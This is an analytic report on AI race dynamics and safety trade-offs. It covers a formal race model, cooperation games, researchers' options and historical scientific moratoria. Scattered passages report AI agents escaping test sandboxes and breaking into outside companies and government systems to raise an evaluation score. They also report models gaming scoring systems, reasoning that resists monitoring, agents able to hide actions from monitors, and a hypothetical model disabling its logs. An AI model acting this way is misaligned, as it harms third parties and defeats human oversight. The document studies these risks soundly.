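# What AI researchers, conferences and professional societies can do about racing and safety trade-offs

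## The race, the safety trade-off and the research community

In an AI race, companies or countries compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Race dynamics are the pressure this competition puts on each of them to move faster. This pressure affects safety because testing a model, studying how it fails and fixing it all take time, and a developer that fears coming second has a reason to spend less time on them. Researchers do much of this work, and they also run conferences, journals and professional societies. How far researchers and these institutions can ease the pressure is uncertain, and the events of 2026 made the question more urgent.

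### Races, trade-offs and their neighbours

In a race, the reward depends on the order of arrival, as it does when two firms chase the same patent. Most competition doesn't work this way, and a bakery that opens second on a street can still do well. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of model capability, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead lasted little more than three months. With leads that short, AI looks rather like ordinary competition, but it becomes a race to the extent that the competitors expect some later lead to last.

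A safety trade-off is a choice in which more safety work slows development, costs money or reduces performance. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accepted one in 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Six weeks is a substantial delay when leads are about three months. Negligence is different, because a developer that skips a test that takes one afternoon, or leaves a known vulnerability open because nobody read the list, takes a risk and saves almost nothing. Competition may make people careless, but the remedy is more diligence, which a rival slowing down would not provide.

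In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes AI companies as facing such a problem, since everyone might be safer if all slowed together, but a company that slows alone risks defeat. This description fits only competitors who would rather all hold back than win. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would itself be a catastrophe may want to win even if the rival offers to wait. Amodei gives this kind of reason for rejecting a full pause when he cites the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first.

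A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Many large technology companies mainly sell products built on other firms' models, so the race affects them less directly. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, and safety research is work whose main effect is to make them less likely to cause harm. Some work has both effects. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and also makes a better product, and researchers could honestly disagree about which effect is the main one.

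### Who is racing at the end of 2026

The leading frontier developers are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Commentators agree that the field has narrowed but disagree about which companies remain in it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, named Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tie at about 174 on Epoch AI's index and have the same list price. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google.

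Anthropic's November stock-market debut and a private placement together raised $107 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pejic puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion and OpenAI's at $10 billion. By Parekh's count, Anthropic has committed to buy about $895 billion of computing power and OpenAI about $750 billion, each roughly eleven times the company's current annualized revenue. A company with commitments that large needs its next model to sell, and would feel some pressure on its launch dates even without a rival.

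Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. The main Chinese developers are the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

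Other measures of the gap give conflicting results. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's October estimate that the best Chinese models lagged by only 3% on LiveBench, a single benchmark on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that by late November the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on a broader index from the firm Artificial Analysis. A difference of a few points on one test can't be converted into months, so Epoch AI's seven-month average is the safer figure.

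People disagree about what a seven-month gap implies. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, argued that with a lead of six to nine months, every month counts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counters that Chinese developers stay close partly by following American ones, for instance by training on the outputs of their models, and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If so, slower progress at the American frontier would slow Chinese developers too. The estimate relies on scarce evidence about how much such copying helps, as its author admits.

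### Why the pace itself became the dispute

Automated AI research means using AI systems to improve AI systems, for example by writing training code and running experiments. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a system designs and develops its successor without human help. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says this is not happening today, though it also says its agents complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

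The most detailed outside evidence on the partial form comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They ruled out a faster build-up of training compute as the cause and, as of October 2026, attributed most of the acceleration to AI. A much weaker figure comes from informal polls and interviews, in which employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Whatever each person gained, the company's models did not improve 12 times as fast.

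Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the findings harder to verify but defended them. He may well be right about the danger, but most of the facts the public would need to judge the pace of development are ones a competitor would like to have.

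If AI speeds up AI development, a three-month lead might widen, whereas earlier leads closed, and each month would matter more to whoever is ahead. Safety researchers would have less time between models, although they could hand some of their work to AI. In 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow its capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping.

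The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei; Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not. In November a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Amodei (2026), set out principles for legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Other critics object to the strategy behind the proposal. Anthropic describes its aim as a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company obliges the rest to copy it. The blogger thezvi replies, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company has to join the race for capability to run this other race, and so spurs on its rivals in both.

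### Where researchers work and what their institutions do

The research community consists of AI researchers in companies, universities and non-profits, and the conferences, journals and professional societies they run. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) reported that more and more researchers work in companies, where they can more easily get the hardware that modern AI needs. McCandlish makes the stronger claim that most research now happens within the frontier developers. He works at one of them, and the claim is more plausible for work on the most capable models than for AI research as a whole.

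The societies still draw heavily on universities. When AAAI surveyed its community for the same report, 67% of the 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. The survey was voluntary, so these shares may not represent the whole community. But if they are roughly right, the people who would vote on a society's rules are mostly not the people who decide to train a frontier model.

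Three annual conferences carry much of the prestige in machine learning: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Volunteer researchers review submissions and choose which papers to accept, and an acceptance helps authors get jobs and promotions. This gives the conferences some influence over what researchers measure and report. They have much less control over what becomes public, since researchers in many areas of AI now release papers before peer review.

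Professional societies such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publish journals, run conferences and write codes of ethics for computing and engineering. AAAI does similar work for AI alone. National academies elect distinguished scientists and advise governments. None of these bodies licenses AI researchers, so a researcher expelled from the ACM can keep working, unlike a doctor who loses her licence.

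### A fault in launch week

Suppose a hypothetical company is a week from launching a coding model when a member of its safety team finds that, on long tasks, the model sometimes switches off the log that lets staff see what it did. Fixing this would take three weeks. A rival is launching on the same day, which would not be surprising given how often companies release models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, or one every three and a half days.

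Suppose a three-week delay would cost the company $200 million in customers who go to the rival, and launching with the fault carries a 2% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $2 billion. The company's expected loss from launching is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it launches. The expected loss to everyone is $1 billion, which is far more than the cost of the delay. If the rival also waited three weeks, few customers would leave, the delay would cost the company perhaps $20 million, and it would wait out of self-interest.

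The researcher who found the fault has the most decisions to make within the week. She chooses how plainly to write it up and whether to put her name to the release. She can propose a compromise between launching and delaying, such as launching with long tasks switched off or starting with a few hundred customers. She can also threaten to resign or go public, which raises what the company stands to lose from an accident. On these numbers, though, that loss would have to reach $10 billion before launching stopped paying.

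A conference can do nothing in seven days because its reviews take months. If it had asked authors years earlier to report whether their models tamper with logs, more teams would have a test for this and fewer would be surprised. A society's code of ethics might give the researcher something to cite when a manager pressures her, but the manager can still find someone else to sign. None of these groups sets the rival's launch date. They could influence it most through an understanding reached beforehand, in which researchers at both companies have persuaded their employers to wait whenever either company finds a fault of this kind.

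Researchers' options change different parts of this calculation. A moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined kind of research for a period or until a condition is met, removes the rival's head start. Refusal and resignation make it harder for a company to go ahead. Publication practice determines who learns of a result and when. It includes staged release, in which a developer publishes in steps and watches for harm between them, and structured access, in which outsiders use or study a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy. Conference rules and professional codes work through norms, which are shared expectations that people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than law. Shared safety research makes the repair easier for everyone. Commitments are promises about future conduct, and a conditional one binds only if others do the same or a stated event occurs. They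 depend on verification, which is outsiders' ability to check that a company keeps its word. Public statements, such as the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in 2026, show governments and rivals how many people would support a slower pace.

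## Why competitors cut corners on safety

In the launch-week example, a company released a faulty model because waiting would have lost it customers to its rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how much safety competitors would give up to stay ahead, which papers on AI races still cite. Much of what researchers can do about racing amounts to changing one of the few quantities in that mathematical model.

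### The model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

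A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, but when μ is small, a mediocre team can take the lead by dropping its precautions.

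Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This can happen because a team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All teams then face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by comparing what one team would gain and lose by cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ, however many teams there are. In that case, the team replaces a rival's victory, worth s(1 − e), with its own, worth s, and gains se. Its expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut only adds a risk ε of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the expected gain and loss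 are equal, which gives s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build AI first and can gain an advantage by skimping on safety. Suppose that no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, that capability can affect the race as much as skimping on safety can (μ = 1), and that each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1). Two teams then each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity (e) to 0.5, they choose the maximum safety level of 1, and the model gives no chance of disaster.

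The two hostile teams would both prefer full safety to the equilibrium, because each would then win half the time with no risk of disaster. Each team's prospects would be worth 0.5 instead of 0.25. They reach the equilibrium in small steps, as each team adjusts to the other's safety level. If one team takes full precautions, the other does best at a safety level of about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to that is about 0.62, and the sequence keeps falling towards 0.5.

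### When knowing more makes things worse

When every team knows every team's capability, the leader wins, but the size of its lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With e = 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1.

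With two teams, μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, because both take full precautions. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if both capabilities are public. Teams without this information set their precautions for the average race, which favors full precautions at these values. Informed teams drop most of their precautions when the race is close. In this model, having no information is always safest. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge in this example, but it is safer when enmity and μ are both low.

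Taken literally, this result suggests that researchers should publish fewer comparisons, which is awkward for a field that values openness. Public leaderboards show companies how close their rivals are, and leads at the frontier have mostly lasted three months or less. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy undermines the trust that any agreement between teams would need. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

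The difference probably arises because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once and have no agreement to keep, so information about their rivals can only give them a reason to take more risk. Firms that pace themselves over months need some way to notice when the other has sped up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself also tends to reduce openness, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Researchers can reasonably conclude that information about who is ahead can intensify a close race, while a cautious company needs information about a rival's precautions before it can trust that rival.

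### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

Drug companies also race to market, but they don't usually skip clinical trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, say the most likely reason is that companies in older industries bear more of the consequences of their failures. Customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages and regulators set a minimum standard. All three pressures are weaker for AI companies.

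Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, so they can't pay more for a safer one. The developer may not be able to judge it either, because nobody fully understands how these models reach their decisions. Liability works badly when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, when it is too diffuse to trace to one company, or when it exceeds what the company can pay. In the launch-week example, the company would have borne $2 billion of a $50 billion accident. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country. If progress came in a sudden jump, a company might gain a decisive lead before any customer or judge could react.

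The remaining option is cooperation, which Askell and colleagues define as companies keeping up an acceptable level of safety work while competing in everything else. In their model, a company believes its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating is worth *a* if the rival also cooperates and *b* if it doesn't. Defecting is worth *c* if the rival cooperates and *d* if it doesn't. The company should cooperate when the expected value of cooperating, *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, is greater than the expected value of defecting, *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

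Each of their five factors favors cooperation by changing one of the five variables in this inequality. High trust raises p. Shared upside raises a, the value of mutual cooperation. Low exposure raises b by reducing a company's loss when its rival cheats. Low advantage reduces c, the reward for cheating on a cooperative rival, and shared downside reduces d, the value of a race in which nobody takes care. The factors reinforce one another because a company that expects its rival to benefit from cooperation has more reason to trust it, and distrust can build in the same way.

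The paper proposes four strategies, which it acknowledges are broad. People in the field can correct false beliefs, such as the belief that two companies' interests conflict more than they do. Companies can work together on research problems they all need solved, within the limits of competition law. They can gradually open parts of their development to outside scrutiny, so that neither side risks much at any one step. Companies, governments or funders can reward good conduct, for instance with early access to the newest computing hardware.

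History gives some support for voluntary cooperation on safety. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice, and observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in the nuclear scheme's agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders. If so, voluntary cooperation worked better when backed by the threat of government penalties.

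### What researchers could change

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it instead lowers the score by k units, the score is c − ks and the same derivation gives s = μ/(kne). With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 1, the same effect as halving enmity. Researchers can influence safety through k, through the other quantities in the model, or through trust, which Askell and colleagues add.

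| Means | What it would change | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Takes a kind of research out of the race | Teams outside the agreement move ahead |
| Refusal and resignation | Lowers the capability of a team that cuts corners | Leavers start a new rival, which raises n |
| Publication practice | Information, and the number of teams able to compete | Secrecy hides broken promises too |
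| Conference rules and professional codes | Price of safety, if good tests become routine | Authors comply on paper only |
| Shared safety research | Price of safety | Teams use the saving to go faster |
| Commitments | Trust, and perhaps enmity | A broken promise leaves less trust than before |
| Public statements | Beliefs about what rivals would accept | Alarm convinces people that a race is on |

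The number of rivals may be the hardest factor to influence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) in 37 countries. Few of them could win, so the number of real rivals is much smaller, but any of them might become a contender if the leaders published everything they knew. Researchers have also added rivals themselves. For example, some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and the result was a second frontier developer. In the model, where all teams are identical, going from two hostile teams to three cuts safety from 0.5 to 0.33. A new team that cares more about safety than the others might make up for that.

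Enmity between teams looks easier to reduce. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims. Sharing the prize would work in the same way, because a team that will receive part of the winner's profits has less reason to mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores this idea with the full-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

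### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so assurance that the other will hold back achieves nothing unless someone also changes the payoffs. In a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. That assurance is enough to solve a stag hunt, and researchers who know and trust colleagues at rival companies could supply some of it.

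The launch-week company was in a stag hunt, because it would have waited if its rival had waited. But the example left out the business a company could win by launching while its rival waited. If that had been worth another $200 million, the company would have launched anyway, and the same fault would have produced a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss the choice countries face. They begin with payoffs that supporters of racing would accept: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, the inequality from Askell and colleagues would require p to be greater than 2, which is impossible because p is a probability. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1, because hasty development could cause catastrophes. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because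 the winner may not gain lasting dominance if rivals can steal its models, sabotage its data centres or stay close behind.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because a country certain that its rival will hold back does equally well either way, while one with the slightest doubt still does better by racing. Their argument therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They find this plausible because a country that races shows its rival that there is something to fear.

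The payoffs become a stag hunt if racing is dangerous even for a country that races alone. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He stresses that such numbers are subjective and that no model supports them. If that risk halves the original payoffs for racing, racing alone is worth 2 and racing together is worth 1. A country then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so this threshold is illustrative.

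US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds nearly the opposite view. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that America can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". In the 2013 model, his view corresponds to an enmity close to 1. Much of the disagreement about which game this is therefore comes from different beliefs about how dangerous the technology is and how bad it would be to lose.

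In the 2013 model, with two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a team whose rival takes full precautions gains by cutting its safety slightly but loses by cutting it a lot. Its prospects are worth 0.5 if it cuts nothing, 0.54 if it cuts safety to 0.82, and 0.44 if it cuts safety to 0.5. The team is therefore tempted to make small cuts, which outsiders are least likely to notice.

People in experiments behave partly as the stag hunt suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants adjusted their choices to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A game can't show how a company board would act, but this result suggests that the second-placed company may need more reassurance than the leader.

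### Does safety always cost speed?

Race models generally assume that safety slows developers down. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, careful developers spend resources on safety that careless ones don't, and they also move more slowly. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *ai arms race* objected that a system needs some safety to work in the real world at all.

Recent test results fit this objection. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models cheat on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of cases. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated about half the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in almost 63% of cases. Two of the companies at the front of the race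 did best on this measure of good behaviour. They may have more money for both capability and safety work, but they didn't have to give up one to get the other.

Customers notice when a model cheats on tasks, but other kinds of safety matter mainly to the people who supervise it, and the evidence on those is less encouraging. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reported that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. But when OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Competition probably does least for these other kinds of safety, because no buyer pays for them directly.

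Speed may also be worth less than the models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and spend less on research. Some studies they cite find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They also note that AI development may have no end point. In a race that continues indefinitely, companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that cheats can expect its rivals to remember it.

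### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of describing AI as a race. They warned that both could raise the chance of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners. They also asked how the research community could respond, including whether it could describe the goal in ways that favour collaboration. In the model's terms, race talk raises enmity and lowers trust, even if the other side is not racing when the talk begins.

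There is some evidence that claims of a Chinese race to build AGI were exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. Beijing has also made no concerted attempt to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably need.

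People who oppose regulation have used the idea of an AI race to support their case. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI companies invoke national security to argue against domestic rules. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians in 2024 that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. Talk of a race can also affect debates in other countries. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that America's new AI plan, which opens with the claim that the country is in a race for global dominance, made it harder for people in China to argue for safeguards.

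Several of these claims come from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind the Transformer article, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also backed think tanks on the other side of the argument. The article acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though their companies spend a fraction of what American companies do. The rivalry between American companies also doesn't depend on China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that the existing race is mainly among companies based in the United States. Changing how people talk about China would do little to slow that race, though it would weaken a common excuse for it.

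### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Direct evidence that competition shortens safety work is hard to find, because companies rarely record a decision to skip something. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. Automation could explain part of that cut. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an earlier Fortune report that OpenAI never gave its team working on how to control far more capable AI the 20% of the company's computing power that it had promised.

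Two research fellows who had written a paper with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, made a broader complaint in October 2026. They told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies had many times failed to deploy safeguards on models they used internally. This is closer to corner-cutting than a short test is. The public never sees these models before release, so neither customers nor reviewers would have noticed the missing safeguards.

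The most serious events of 2026 happened during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that they did so to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI's models also gained access to Australian and Canadian government systems. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its models acted without permission against real systems during exercises that should have been isolated. The same month, one of OpenAI's research models got limited access to the internet. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by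 its agents.

In these incidents, two leading developers ran powerful models in test environments that failed to contain them. The incidents don't show that competition was the reason, since a company without rivals can also set up a test badly through negligence. But statements by the companies' own staff suggest a trade-off. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills 2026), industry insiders say the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

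Some developers have nonetheless chosen to slow down. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". It paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company blocked internet access during this second pause, had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authority. Anthropic announced its six-week delay later in the year.

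A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would have done none of this unless its rivals had done the same. The most likely explanation is that the incidents changed the payoffs. An agent that breaks into other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so the developer bears much more of the harm than in the launch-week example. That would also explain why the second pause was short. OpenAI ended it within weeks, when it judged that it had dealt with the immediate danger, and the pause did not require the company to give up its place in the race.

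Some critics doubt the motives behind the wider calls for restraint. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that many of these views are genuinely held, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Rules that applied to everyone might protect the two companies' position. This objection is stronger against appeals for legislation than against the pauses, which held back only the company that made them.

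Outsiders still have few ways to tell how much the pauses improved safety. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing was still internal to the companies in November 2026. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

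## Voluntary moratoria: when scientists held back before

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 stopped work at one company and left its rivals free to catch up. Under a moratorium, all the companies would have stopped together. Scientists have tried voluntary moratoria several times. Some lasted a year or more, and one failed within weeks.

A moratorium differs from a ban, which has no planned end and usually has legal force. It also differs from a pause by one laboratory, which needs nobody else's agreement and so doesn't solve a collective action problem. In a publication delay, the experiments continue and only the results stay private. The physicists who studied uranium in 1939 attempted such a delay. This section includes their case because, as with scientists who agree to stop work, any group that held back would lose out if another group didn't.

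### Uranium fission, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make a bomb. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, but leading British physicists thought his ideas were unworkable and secrecy was alien to science. In January 1939 he learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction was possible.

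*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject and that a cable might follow. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

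Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority of his colleagues. The Columbia group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

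Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news release had also led the French to think that American results were already leaking. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which started official research programmes.

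The second attempt, in 1940, worked. The American government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a review committee before printing them. The review committee circulated sensitive papers to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission.

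Breit promised later credit, much as the 1939 plan had, but now France was falling to Germany and he needed only one country's journals to agree. Szilard worried that secrecy would make young physicists sacrifice their careers, and he suggested extra pay for them. The secrecy slowed allied research as well as Germany's. Fermi's group had found that carbon could be used to build a reactor but kept the result secret. German scientists made a faulty measurement, ruled carbon out and turned to a much scarcer material. British scientists, and French ones who had escaped to Britain, also passed over carbon.

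### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In a letter published in July 1974, he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

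No one is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if safeguards matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still not be done. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

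The moratorium lasted about seven months, but some experiments waited much longer because few laboratories had the facilities the guidelines required. When the feared accidents didn't happen, the NIH relaxed its rules in stages. The lack of accidents could mean that the precautions worked or that the original danger was small, and we can't tell which from the history alone.

### Bird flu, 2012
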